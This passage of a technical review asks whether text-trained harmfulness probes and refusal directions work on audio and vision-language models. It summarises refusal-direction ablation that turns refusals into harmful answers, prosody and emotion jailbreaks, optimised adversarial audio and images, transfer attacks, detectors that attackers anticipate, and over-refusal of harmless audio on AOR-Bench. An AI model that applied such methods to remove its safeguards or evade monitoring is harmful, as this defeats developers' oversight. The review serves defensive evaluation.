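$$G = \log \sum_{t \in R} e^{z_t} - \log \sum_{t \in C} e^{z_t}.$$

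The set $R$ contains tokens that begin refusals, such as "I'm" and "Sorry", and $C$ contains tokens that begin helpful answers, such as "Sure" and "Here". The margin is therefore the log odds of a refusal opener over a helpful one.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Omni, which has 28 backbone layers. Foo and Lee tested the directions on 238 harmful recordings about drugs, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and fraud. They had fitted the directions on other kinds of harm.

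| Where they removed the direction | Change in refusal margin |
|---|---|
| Projector, one direction | −0.013 |
| Projector, 16 directions | −0.14 |
| Layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 |

Before the intervention, the average margin was 6.85, or odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of a refusal opener. Removing the direction at layer 16 lowered the margin to −0.25, which slightly favours a helpful opener. Using random directions instead changed the margin by at most 0.02 at any of these places.

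The test at the projector could miss information about harm that is spread over many positions, in a form that no single direction captures. Each vector there covers a fraction of a second of sound, so the average over a clip is unlikely to capture the meaning of a sentence. When Foo and Lee set the whole output of the audio encoder to zero in a check on 16 clips, the margin fell by 4.7, so the model was using the audio.

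The layer 16 direction, like Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction, also has an effect when added, at least on the margin. Adding it to harmless recordings raised their margin by 7.24, while adding a random direction lowered it by 0.24. Foo and Lee also recorded each harmful prompt's coordinate along the direction, removed the direction, and then restored that coordinate alone, which recovered 95% of the lost margin.

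### A text direction applied to speech

To compare modalities, Foo and Lee fed the same prompts to Qwen2.5-Omni's backbone as text and fitted a direction to those. Removing this text-fitted direction at layer 16 while the model processed speech had 99% of the effect of removing the audio-fitted one. Removing the audio-fitted direction while the model processed text had 73% of the effect of removing the text-fitted one. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.76.

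That cosine also gives a rough idea of how a text-trained probe would score the recordings. Write $a$ for the audio-fitted direction, $t$ for the text-fitted one and $D$ for the distance between the mean states of harmful and harmless recordings. Since $a$ points along that difference, the gap between the two groups' average scores on the text direction is

$$t \cdot (D\,a) = D \cos(t, a) = 0.76\,D .$$

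The text direction therefore keeps about three quarters of the audio direction's gap. This is encouraging, but the AUROC also depends on the spread of the scores along $t$, which Foo and Lee don't report.

The experiment also doesn't test whether a threshold set on text works for speech. Ablation sets the coordinate to zero whatever its starting value, so the effect could be just as strong if speech had moved every score to the wrong side of the threshold. Guo and colleagues' measurements of audio drift are a reason to test the threshold on speech.

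Shared wording explains only part of the effect. Foo and Lee fitted a direction on 541 pairs and tested it on paraphrased recordings of 47 other prompts. They kept only paraphrases that shared little vocabulary with the original. Removing the direction had 0.75 times as much effect on these recordings as on word-for-word readings of the same prompts.

The model may also be working from an internal transcript of the speech, and two papers make this quite likely. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) reports that the word being spoken could be recovered from the hidden states of three speech models, mostly in the intermediate layers, although the models were not trained to transcribe. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) adds causal evidence. Erasing the text-like representations inside speech models made their accuracy collapse, while erasing random representations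 of the same size did not.

An internal transcript helps a developer who wants to catch harmful words, because it resembles the text the probe was trained on. But it also means the 0.99 result may not hold when the model transcribes the words incorrectly, or when the harm isn't in the words.

### Harm or sentence form

Foo and Lee found that harmful and harmless recordings were almost perfectly separable at every backbone layer they tested in Qwen2.5-Omni, with an AUROC of at least 0.997. But removing the direction at layer 8 had about a seventieth of the effect of removing it at layer 16. They conclude that safety audits should use interventions instead of relying on probes alone.

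A probe at layer 8 could still be useful despite the weak effect there, because a filter can use a signal that the model doesn't act on. Layer 8 may also matter more than the single-layer test suggests. Removing the directions of layers 8 to 15 together lowered the margin by 6.01, perhaps because later layers can compensate for a loss in one layer but not in eight. But layer 15 has a large effect alone, so the joint test doesn't establish how much layer 8 contributes.

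The bigger problem for probes is that the AUROC may reflect sentence form rather than harmfulness. The harmful prompts are phrased as natural commands, while the harmless ones come from a fixed bank of templates. A direction could separate them by that difference alone, much as a probe could separate AdvBench from Alpaca by the final full stop. The direction was also fitted on audio and tested on the same categories of harm, so the AUROC describes a retrained detector and is no evidence that a text-trained probe would work on audio without retraining.

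Foo and Lee checked how much the templates mattered by refitting the layer-16 direction with natural harmless prompts from XSTest. Removing the new direction lowered the margin by only 1.79, compared with 7.10 for the original direction. From a starting margin of 6.85, a drop of 1.79 would still leave odds of about 160 to 1 in favour of refusal. They also fitted directions to pairs of harmless groups, which don't differ systematically in harm. Removing these directions changed the margin by 0.47 on average, but in one of the eight cases it changed by 1.89, slightly more than when the XSTest direction was removed.

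So the evidence that this direction is specific to harm is fairly weak. The evidence about which layer matters is stronger, because the XSTest version also had a far larger effect at layer 16 than at layer 8, where its effect was 0.03.

### When the margin moves but the answer doesn't

The same contrast between backbone and audio interface appeared in the other models. Removing a direction at the interface changed the margin by −0.004 in Voxtral, +0.40 in Ultravox and −0.07 in DeSTA2.5. The table gives the backbone results, with the last column showing the share of refusals that became harmful answers after the removal.

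| Model | Harmful requests refused | Margin before | Change at backbone layer | Refusals turned into harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 100% | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68% | 2.97 | −4.22 | 24% |
| Voxtral | 60% | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Ultravox | 83% | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 87% | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |

The change for Audio Flamingo 3 isn't comparable with the others, because Foo and Lee fitted and tested its direction on the same 41 refused prompts.

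Similar changes in the margin had very different effects on the answers, probably in large part because the models started from different margins. Subtracting the change from the original margin leaves about 5.4 for Ultravox and 2.2 for DeSTA2.5, which still favours refusal, while Qwen2.5-Omni and Voxtral end up below zero. This calculation is rough because the two columns come from separate runs. The first token also predicts the rest of the answer imperfectly. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the sign of the margin matched a judge's label for the full answer in 81% of 180 cases, but in only 70% of the cases where the researchers had removed the direction.

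Foo and Lee left out a sixth model, LLaMA-Omni, because it refused almost nothing. OmniGuard's retrained audio classifier averaged 93.1% on this model, so the model's hidden states evidently contain information about harm that it rarely uses to refuse. A test based on the refusal margin would have missed this information, which a probe can detect.

### A steering vector with the opposite sign

*SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict these results. It reports that steering with directions from speech fails, and that effective directions have to come from text.

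The main test set is based on FigStep's questions. A language model rewrote each harmful question into a similar but harmless one, and a text-to-speech system read out both. For example, "How can I make a fake bank statement?" became a question about how to obtain an official one. The experiments used 100 pairs to compute steering vectors and 250 to test them.

One vector came from the mean states of the safe and harmful recordings:

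$$v = \mu_{\text{safe}} - \mu_{\text{harm}} .$$

They added a tenth of this vector to the hidden states as the model generated its answer. A second vector was the mean for harmful recordings the model had refused minus the mean for those it had answered. The table shows attack success rates for both vectors and for the SARSteer defence.

| Model | No steering | Safe minus harmful | Refused minus answered | SARSteer |
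|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 51.6% | 84.0% | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| Kimi-Audio | 15.6% | 72.4% | 30.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 42.0% | 58.8% | 52.3% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 7.2% | 62.8% | 15.2% | 5.2% |
| Voxtral-Mini-3B | 34.0% | 50.8% | 26.8% | 30.0% |

Earlier work on text would predict the failure of the safe-minus-harmful vector. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) defines the usual refusal direction as the harmful mean minus the harmless mean. Lin and colleagues added the reverse. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises Arditi and colleagues' results as showing that this suppresses refusal of harmful requests. Pushing a harmful request towards the states of safe ones makes it look like a request that the model should answer.

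With the sign corrected, the result is closer to evidence that a direction computed from speech controls refusal. It also fits Foo and Lee's experiment, in which adding the harmful-minus-harmless direction raised the refusal margin of harmless speech. However, Lin and colleagues don't report a control using a random vector of the same size, so some of the lost refusals could come from disturbing the model's activations in general.

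The sign doesn't explain why the refused-minus-answered vector, which should have increased refusal, lowered it in four of the five models. Kimi-Audio and Qwen3-Omni answered few harmful requests, so their mean for answered requests was probably computed from only a few examples. But Qwen2-Audio answered about half of the harmful requests and had the worst result. The refused and answered requests may have differed in subject. If so, the vector would partly encode the subject. These results are evidence against this way of deriving a steering vector from speech.

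SARSteer's own vector comes from text in an unusual sense. Lin and colleagues ran each harmful recording twice, once with its normal typed instruction and once with the typed sentence "I cannot assist with that." added, and took the difference between the mean states:

$$\hat v = \mu_{\text{harm + refusal text}} - \mu_{\text{harm}} .$$

Both means include the same harmful speech, so the vector captures the effect of a typed refusal. A text-trained probe captures the difference between harmful and harmless typed requests. To limit false refusals, Lin and colleagues also removed the part of $\hat v$ that lies in the ten directions along which harmless recordings vary most. If the columns of $U$ are those directions, the final vector is

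$$\hat v_\perp = (I - UU^{\top})\,\hat v .$$

The defence worked well on Qwen2-Audio but hardly helped on Voxtral. On Qwen2-Audio, it cut attack success by about 41 points and raised the balanced refusal rate from 70.2% to 80.0%. This rate is the average of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of safe ones answered.

Its vector would still make a poor detector. On 100 harmful and 100 safe recordings, the average projections onto it were −552 and −651, with standard deviations of 292 and 63. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the AUROC is about

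$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{-552 + 651}{\sqrt{292^2 + 63^2}}\right) \approx 0.63,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Lin and colleagues averaged these projections over all layers, and a single well-chosen layer might do better. But a vector that makes a model refuse clearly doesn't have to be one that recognises harmful speech.

### Early separation of harmful and safe speech

Lin and colleagues attribute the failure of steering vectors derived from speech to the layout of Qwen2-Audio's hidden states. In their two-dimensional plots, typed harmful and safe questions overlapped in the early layers and separated in the middle ones, while spoken harmful and safe questions were separate in every layer. They argue that this separation leaves no shared region through which a vector could move a harmful spoken input towards a safe one.

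Separation isn't normally an obstacle to steering, since the difference between the two groups defines the steering vector. It is still odd that the groups separate so early, because a model needs some processing to tell a harmful question about bank statements from a harmless one. Lin and colleagues suggest that the audio encoder has already done much of this processing before the backbone starts. The encoder does have 32 layers, but it mainly has to represent sound.

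The early separation could also come from how the recordings sound. If length, pauses, loudness or synthesiser artefacts differ even slightly between the harmful and safe sets, an early layer could separate them without any information about meaning. Differences in wording alone are unlikely to be enough, because the typed versions of the same pairs overlapped in the early layers.

As further evidence, the paper compares the two groups using centred kernel alignment (CKA). If the rows of $X$ are the states of the harmful questions and the rows of $Y$ those of their safe partners, each with its own average subtracted, the linear version is

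$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert X^{\top} Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The value was 0.67 for typed questions and 0.06 for spoken ones. CKA doesn't measure separation, though. If every harmful state were exactly the same step away from its safe partner, CKA would be 1, and a linear probe could still tell the groups apart perfectly. A low value means that questions which resemble each other in the harmful set have partners that don't resemble each other in the safe set. Since the paired questions share most of their words, 0.06 is surprisingly low, and it may mean that something other than the words dominates these states.

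As controls, researchers could fit a direction on one voice and test it on another, check how well clip length alone predicts the label, or synthesise the same harmless sentences in two batches and see whether the batches separate. Foo and Lee repeated their comparison of layer 16 and the projector with three more synthetic voices and found the same contrast, so their result doesn't depend on one voice.

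### Accent, emotion, speed and noise

Studies of natural variation in speech have measured the model's answers instead of a probe's scores, and they disagree sharply even about one model.

Lin and colleagues found that changing how a request was spoken had almost no effect on Qwen2-Audio. Of 50 harmful requests in each condition, the model gave harmful answers to one in the original voice, two with laughter, and none with a changed accent or with emphasis.

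Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*. They synthesised AdvBench's 520 requests in six emotions, keeping the words and the speaker the same, and had people check the recordings. Qwen2-Audio gave unsafe answers to between 1.2% and 2.8% of the requests, depending on the emotion. Qwen2.5-Omni's rates were all below 0.4%. MiniCPM-o-2.6 was more sensitive to emotion, and its rate rose from 3.3% for neutral speech to 8.0% for angry speech and 16.9% for the angriest recordings.

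Averaged over the emotions, six of the ten models in the same study gave unsafe answers more often to speech than to typed requests, and four did so less often. SALMONN-13B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 48.5% with typed requests to 73.6% with speech, while Qwen2.5-Omni's fell from 1.0% to 0.2%.

Qian and Li (2026), in *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, also kept the words and the voice the same but got very different results for Qwen2-Audio. The model gave harmful answers to 4 of 95 requests when the speech was neutral, 32 when it was fast, 35 when it was angry and 38 when it was panicked.

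The two studies found similar rates for neutral speech (1.5% and 4.2%) but very different rates for angry speech (1.2% and 36.8%). Qian and Li used a different synthesiser, took some of their requests from HarmBench as well as AdvBench, and judged the answers differently. The speech in their recordings may also be more extreme, and faster or more agitated speech is harder to recognise. They removed three requests for transcription errors but acknowledge that some recognition differences could remain. Running one team's recordings through the other's evaluation would show whether the audio or the scoring explains the gap.

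Large effects also appear when an attacker can try many versions. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026), plain spoken requests succeeded 7.1% of the time across ten open models. When the attacker could try 20 versions that varied in language, accent, emotion, age, gender and speed, at least one succeeded for 45.8% of requests. This doesn't mean that a typical accent or emotion is dangerous. If the 20 tries were independent, a success rate of $p$ per try would give

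$$1 - (1 - p)^{20} = 0.458, \qquad p \approx 0.03,$$

which is lower than the rate for plain speech. Tries on the same request aren't independent, so the true average is probably higher, but the search itself accounts for much of the increase.

Noise can make a model look safer. Adding random noise to Lin and colleagues' recordings lowered attack success on Qwen2-Audio from 51.6% to 27.2%. They attribute the drop partly to the model no longer understanding the speech. A probe's score could fall for the same reason, but a missed detection would then matter less because the model couldn't follow the request either.

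A harmfulness probe would still catch a request spoken in a panicked voice if the panic changes only whether the model refuses, but if it changes how the model represents the words, the probe might fail too. Scoring the same sentence in a neutral and a panicked voice with one frozen probe would distinguish these cases, and Qian and Li's recordings would suit this test well.

### Harmless speech that sounds dangerous

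False alarms on speech can depend on sounds that a transcript leaves out. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) combines speech that sounds harmful with background audio that gives it an innocent explanation, such as the sounds of a kitchen, a sports event or an emergency response. It has 500 basic recordings, ten for each of 50 background scenes, and 3,000 in total counting versions that vary the speed, emotion and speaker's gender. In a check of 50 recordings, human annotators judged 92.0% of the requests harmful without the background and 95.3% harmless with it.

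All 12 models refused some of the harmless combinations, from 17.8% for Qwen2-Audio to 66.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8%. Every model's average refusal rate fell when Yang and colleagues added a written description of the background sounds, so the models had been making too little use of the sounds themselves. Asking the model to reason about the whole scene first also reduced refusals, from 43% to 18% for GPT-Audio.

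A text-trained probe would probably flag many of these recordings too, because the words themselves sound harmful. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much a developer trusts background sound. Someone could play kitchen noises while asking for dangerous instructions, so a cautious developer might reasonably have the filter ignore the background. The benchmark is better for showing that a probe responds only to the words than for setting its false-alarm rate, because ordinary users rarely say things that sound this dangerous.

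Yang and colleagues also tried steering, by subtracting the difference between the mean states of refused and answered recordings. In the three open models they tested, this reduced both false refusals and refusals of harmful requests, and the combined score got worse. The subtracted difference seems to reflect refusal in general, so removing it doesn't help the model tell an innocent scene from a harmful request.

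The effects of speed, emotion and gender were inconsistent. Faster speech raised false refusals in Gemini 2.5 and lowered them in MiMo-V2-Omni. Qwen3-Omni refused 49.8% of the recordings with a male voice and 41.8% with a female voice. If a probe's scores vary in the same way, a single threshold could produce more false alarms for some speakers than for others, which an average over all speakers would hide.

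### Speech that nobody wrote down first

In nearly all of these experiments, text-to-speech software reads a written sentence aloud. This allows a clean comparison with typed prompts, but it favours text-trained probes because the sentences are complete, grammatical and clearly pronounced. People asking for something aloud hesitate, correct themselves, leave words out and refer to things they said earlier. Many of the sentences also come from AdvBench, which favours the probes further because its requests are so widely used in safety research that models refuse them unusually reliably.

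These studies used few human recordings. Foo and Lee used none. Qian and Li recorded three people reading the same 20 prompts. Those recordings are a useful check on the synthesiser, but they are not spontaneous speech, and there are far too few of them to estimate a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Read-aloud tests also can't cover harm that depends on the sound. A threat can use harmless words in a menacing tone, and a question about a noise in the recording may be dangerous only because of what is making it. An internal transcript would lose this information. The hidden states might keep some of it, since *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* reports that acoustic information persists but fades as the text-like representations form. An early layer might therefore retain more of the tone, but a text direction has the strongest effect on refusal in later layers.

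For ordinary speech, a developer could also transcribe the request with a speech recogniser and apply the text-trained probe to the transcript. This would avoid the modality gap but require an extra model and introduce recognition errors. None of the steering and ablation studies compares the two approaches, so they don't show whether probing the audio model's hidden states catches harmful requests that a probe on the transcript would miss.

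## Tests against images and audio optimised to break the model

An optimised image or recording may contain no words that a person can read or hear, unlike a request drawn as an image or spoken in a panicked voice.

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) compares how many possible inputs text and images give an attacker. A 20-token text attack has roughly $10^{100}$ possible versions. A 512×512 colour image has 786,432 values with 256 levels each, which gives about $10^{1{,}900{,}000}$ versions. Even if the attacker can change each value by at most one level, about $10^{375{,}000}$ of these images look the same as the original.

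Attackers can also optimise images and audio more easily than text. *SpeechGuard* (Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2024) notes that an attacker can adjust a sound wave gradually but has to choose among separate tokens when changing text. With full access to the speech models tested, attackers succeeded about 90% of the time by making barely perceptible changes to a recording.

In many of these attacks, the harmful request appears in plain typed or spoken words, and the optimised signal only makes the model comply. A harmfulness probe could still catch the request. But the optimised signal passes through the same layers that the probe reads, so it could also change the harmfulness score, even if the attacker doesn't know about the probe.

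### Noise that becomes words

In *I am bad*, Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) studied how an audio model interprets optimised sound. They used SALMONN-7B, which has one encoder for speech and another for general sounds, both of which produce output people can read. They optimised clips to bring out insulting language and combined them with harmful typed prompts that the model normally refuses. The best clips succeeded on up to 65% of prompts for the kind of insult they were optimised for, and they also worked on other kinds of harm. The model still answered most of a set of simple reasoning questions correctly, so the clips hadn't just stopped it from working.

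When the researchers did not limit the changes to the audio, the speech encoder transcribed the noise as words, often hostile statements in the first person. The sound encoder started to label a music clip as speech. The optimisation had apparently produced something close to language, which a filter on the transcript might catch.

When the changes were limited so that a listener wouldn't notice them, the transcripts stayed the same as for the original recordings, but the clips still succeeded on 7% to 40% of prompts. Plain random noise succeeded on 8%, so the low end of that range means little, but the high end is good evidence that a clip can break the model without changing the transcript. A text-trained probe run on the transcript therefore doesn't receive what the attacker added. A probe on the model's hidden states would at least receive the altered signal, but the experiment didn't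 test one.

Some audio clips made the model produce toxic output even when the request was harmless. One one-second snippet did this for 14 of 24 harmless prompts. A low score from a harmfulness probe would be correct for those prompts, so a developer would also need to check the model's answers.

### Frequency and depth in an attack on Qwen2-Audio

*Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines AdvWave-P, an attack that adds quiet noise to a spoken request. On 520 AdvBench requests, the attack raised Qwen2-Audio's rate of harmful answers from 0.8% to 76.7%.

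The researchers first divided the added noise into eight frequency bands and removed one band at a time, leaving the speech unchanged. Removing the highest band, from 5.6 to 8 kHz, cut the success rate to 5%, while removing any other band left it between 7% and 29%. The highest band probably had the largest effect because of its energy rather than its frequency. It held 24% of the noise's energy, more than any other band, and ranking the bands by energy almost perfectly predicted how much removing each one reduced the success rate. When the researchers redrew the bands to hold equal energy, removing any one of them cut the success rate to between 7% and 16%.

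The attack therefore seems to be spread across the spectrum and easy to disrupt. A finer division into 16 bands again pointed to a narrow band near the top, but that test had no matched control. These experiments removed parts of only the added noise, whereas a real filter would have to process the noise and the speech together and could make the speech harder to understand.

The researchers then measured how much each band affected the hidden states. For input $i$ and layer $l$, let $\bar h_i^{\,l}$ be the average state over the audio positions. The effect of band $b$ is

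$$\Delta^{l}(b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\lVert \bar h_i^{\,l}(\text{attacked}) - \bar h_i^{\,l}(\text{attacked, without } b) \big\rVert_2 .$$

Removing a band was more likely to stop the attack if that band moved the hidden states further, even after adjusting for energy and for differences between prompts. This association grew with depth. Each one-unit increase in the normalised distance the hidden states moved multiplied the odds of stopping the attack by about 1.9 at the projector's output and 2.5 at layer 30.

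This doesn't show that the attack takes effect in the late layers. In a separate test on 12 recordings, the researchers removed a band from the noise, then copied the fully attacked audio states back into the model at one layer. Copying them back restored the attack in 83% of cases at the projector's output, 33% at layer 12 and none from layer 18 onwards. By then, later positions in the prompt had already incorporated information from the weakened audio, so restoring the audio positions came too late. The test can't locate an effect that builds up over many layers.

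### Detecting the alteration or the harm

Chen and colleagues also trained linear probes to tell attacked recordings from clean ones, using 50 prompts. The probes had an AUROC of 1.0 at every layer sampled. Clean and attacked recordings overlapped in two-dimensional plots of the same kind of hidden states, so overlap in such a plot is poor evidence that a probe would fail.

These probes detect the alteration rather than harm. Both the clean and the attacked recordings contained harmful requests, so a good harmfulness probe should flag both. The table shows how alteration detectors and harmfulness probes should respond.

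| Recording | Harmfulness probe | Alteration detector |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, clean | Flag | Pass |
| Harmful request, attacked | Flag | Flag |
| Harmless request, clean | Pass | Pass |
| Harmless request, attacked | Pass | Flag |

The probes in this test were also retrained detectors. Running a text-trained probe on the same clean and attacked recordings, along with harmless ones, would be a simple way to test whether the added noise hides the harm.

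The layer-30 probe, which reads the model's hidden states, had an AUROC of 1.0 against both clean audio and speech with ordinary noise or compression. A simple classifier trained on the model's input spectrogram did about as well, with AUROCs of 1.0 and 0.999, so reading the hidden states gave no advantage in these tests.

Spectral flatness, a simpler detector that measures how noise-like a sound is, separated attacked recordings from clean ones perfectly. Its AUROC was only 0.57, barely above chance, when it had to separate attacked recordings from ones with ordinary noise or compression. In use, it would have flagged people calling from noisy rooms, and a test that compared attacked recordings only with clean ones would have missed this problem.

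### Disagreement between layers

Another way to detect an altered image is to check whether probes at different layers disagree. One exploratory experiment used an image classifier built on CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared vector space. Linear probes at each layer detected simple concepts such as "ovaloid", "sphere" and "yellow" in pictures of fruit and vegetables.

As an attack changed the classifier's answer for a lemon to "tomato", the last layer's probe readings fell for "ovaloid" and rose for "sphere". The first layer's reading for "sphere" didn't change. When the target was a banana, which is yellow like a lemon, the reading for "yellow" stayed the same throughout. So the attack seemed to change the concepts that distinguished the two answers, mostly in the later layers. A large disagreement between early and late probes could therefore indicate an attack.

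This idea is promising, but it has been tested on only a few example images, with no measured detection rate or false-alarm rate. Even on unaltered pictures, some concepts become readable only in later layers, so some disagreement between layers is normal.

The same problem would affect harmfulness probes. The layer choices for HiddenDetect and SALLIE suggest that signals of harm tend to appear in later layers for images than for text, so a low early score followed by a high late one could be normal for a harmful picture. The fruit experiment also probed the vision encoder, while a text-trained harmfulness probe can only read the language backbone. A developer would have to measure how much early and late scores in the backbone usually differ on ordinary images before treating a large difference as suspicious.

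### Response profiles

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, also worked with CLIP-style classifiers. They compare each image with 70 general text prompts about animals, vehicles, food and other broad subjects. If the rows of $Z_T$ are the prompts' vectors and $z_I(x)$ is the image's vector, all scaled to length one, the image's response profile is

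$$s(x) = Z_T\, z_I(x),$$

a list of 70 similarities. A small neural network then uses 43 features, most of them computed from this list. They include how the similarities are spread over the subjects, whether related prompts give similar values, how far the profile is from those of clean images, and how much it changes when the image is slightly shifted or blurred.

Measuring stability under small changes helped most. In one test, the detector caught 74% of attacked images at a 5% false-positive rate using mainly the spread over subjects, 88% after adding stability, and 93% with all the features. This fits the audio results, where removing almost any part of the added noise weakened the attack. Peri and colleagues exploited the same weakness by adding random noise to the recording, which substantially lowered attack success. Checking stability slows detection, though. The full detector took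 about 29 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 for a simple check of the classifier's confidence.

The detector's AUROC was between 0.91 and just under 1.0 across three image collections, three encoders and five kinds of attack. Its AUROC was still at least 0.90 when it was trained on one kind of attack and tested on the other four. The attacks altered images to make a classifier mislabel them, so the results don't show how well the detector would detect jailbreaks of a model that answers questions.

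### Attackers who know about the detector

A detector that catches a new kind of attack may still miss attacks from someone who knows about the detector. Every attack in the tests above targeted only the classifier, so the attacker had no reason to remove traces that the detector could pick up.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested attacks that took the detector into account. The detector's average AUROC was 0.79 on one image collection and 0.84 on another, compared with 0.99 on both when the same three kinds of attack were aimed only at the classifier. The two tests used slightly different set-ups, so some of the drop may have other causes. In the harder test, the detector still did better than four simpler ones, whose averages ranged from 0.65 to 0.75.

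If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, these averages correspond, at a 5% false-positive rate, to catching about 97% and 93% of attacks in the easier test and only about 31% and 40% in the harder one. The assumption seems reasonable here because, in the one case where the researchers measured both figures, the predicted detection rate matches the measured rate of 93%.

A detector's performance against attackers who ignore it is a poor guide to its performance against attackers who know about it. This concern also applies to harmfulness probes, but no published evaluation seems to have tested a text-trained probe on a multimodal model against inputs optimised to evade the probe. If the model's weights are public, keeping the probe secret may help less than expected, because developers often train probes on public prompts with standard methods, so an attacker could guess roughly what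 the probe detects.

### Transfer between models

An attacker who can't access a model's weights can optimise an image on another model and hope that it also works on the target. This usually failed in 2024, when Schaeffer and colleagues tested it on more than 40 open vision-language models. The images always worked on the models they were optimised on, usually within 500 optimisation steps, but had little or no effect on others, even when the two models shared a vision encoder or a language backbone. Optimising one image on eight models at once didn't help.

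The images transferred only between almost identical models. When two models started from the same components and differed only in some extra training data, an image optimised on one raised the other's score for harmful and helpful answers from about 15% to 40–60%, compared with about 88% for the original target. Images optimised on eight models closely related to a target worked nearly as well as a direct attack on that target. But images did not transfer to a version whose projector had gone through a separate first stage of training. This suggests that transfer depends heavily on how image features enter the backbone.

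Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation. Suppose one model computes $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its internal representation of the input. A second model rotates that representation and adjusts its weights to match:

$$\tilde f(x) = (Q^{\top} w) \cdot (Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w \cdot \phi(x).$$

The two models give the same answer to every input, so any change to the input affects both equally. But adding a vector $\delta$ directly to the internal representation changes the first model's output by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot Q\delta$. If $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions and $\delta$ is the most effective change for the first model, the effect on the second has an average size of about

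$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

relative to the effect on the first. With 4,096 dimensions this is about 1.2%, and half the time it goes in the wrong direction.

On this account, text is an input that vision-language models share, while an image acts more like a change to the backbone's internal representation. The researchers found that text attacks transferred between models, with success rates of up to 100%, but image attacks transferred only when the projectors' outputs had similar geometry. Treating an image as an internal change is partly an analogy, because every model still receives the same pixels, but it fits the failed transfer to the model with the differently trained projector.

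The explanation is mildly encouraging for probes on closed models, because an image optimised against a probe on one model would be unlikely to fool a probe on a model with different geometry. But developers can't rely on the 2024 failures, because *JailBound* (2025) reports success rates of about 57% to 75% for attacks transferred to three closed models. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) aims to create a single image that works on models the attacker has never had access to, so researchers evidently no longer think such attacks are hopeless.

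Audio attacks still transfer poorly, which is closer to the results from 2024. In *SpeechGuard*, attacks succeeded only about 10% of the time when the attacker reused changes made for a different model or recording. Chen and colleagues found no transfer between Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni in either direction.

### What a defensive test should report

A fair test of a probe has to state whether the attacker had the model's weights, whether they knew about the probe and its threshold, and how many attempts they could make. Without this information, a detection rate is hard to interpret.

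The test also has to report false alarms on harmless inputs at the threshold the developer would use. Those inputs should include compressed photos, noisy recordings and harmless requests with the same kind of alteration as the attacks.

Finally, the test has to check whether the model's answers were actually harmful. Peri and colleagues found that speech models sometimes misheard a question and gave an irrelevant answer, so they scored relevance separately from safety, and helpfulness on a set of harmless questions. An automatic judge can make mistakes too. Chen and colleagues compared theirs with a human annotator on 120 answers to attacked recordings. It wrongly called 9.5% of the harmless answers harmful and missed 13.1% of the harmful ones. A standard correction for these errors gives

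$$\frac{0.767 - 0.095}{1 - 0.095 - 0.131} \approx 0.87,$$

so the attack's true success rate was probably nearer 87% than the reported 77%. The estimate is uncertain, because only 21 of the 120 answers were harmless according to the annotator.

A test should count the requests that the model answered harmfully and the probe missed. This number can't be worked out from separate totals for harmful answers and detections. If an attack gets harmful answers to 77 of 100 requests and the probe flags 60 of the 100, anywhere from 17 to 40 harmful answers could get past the probe, depending on which requests it flagged.
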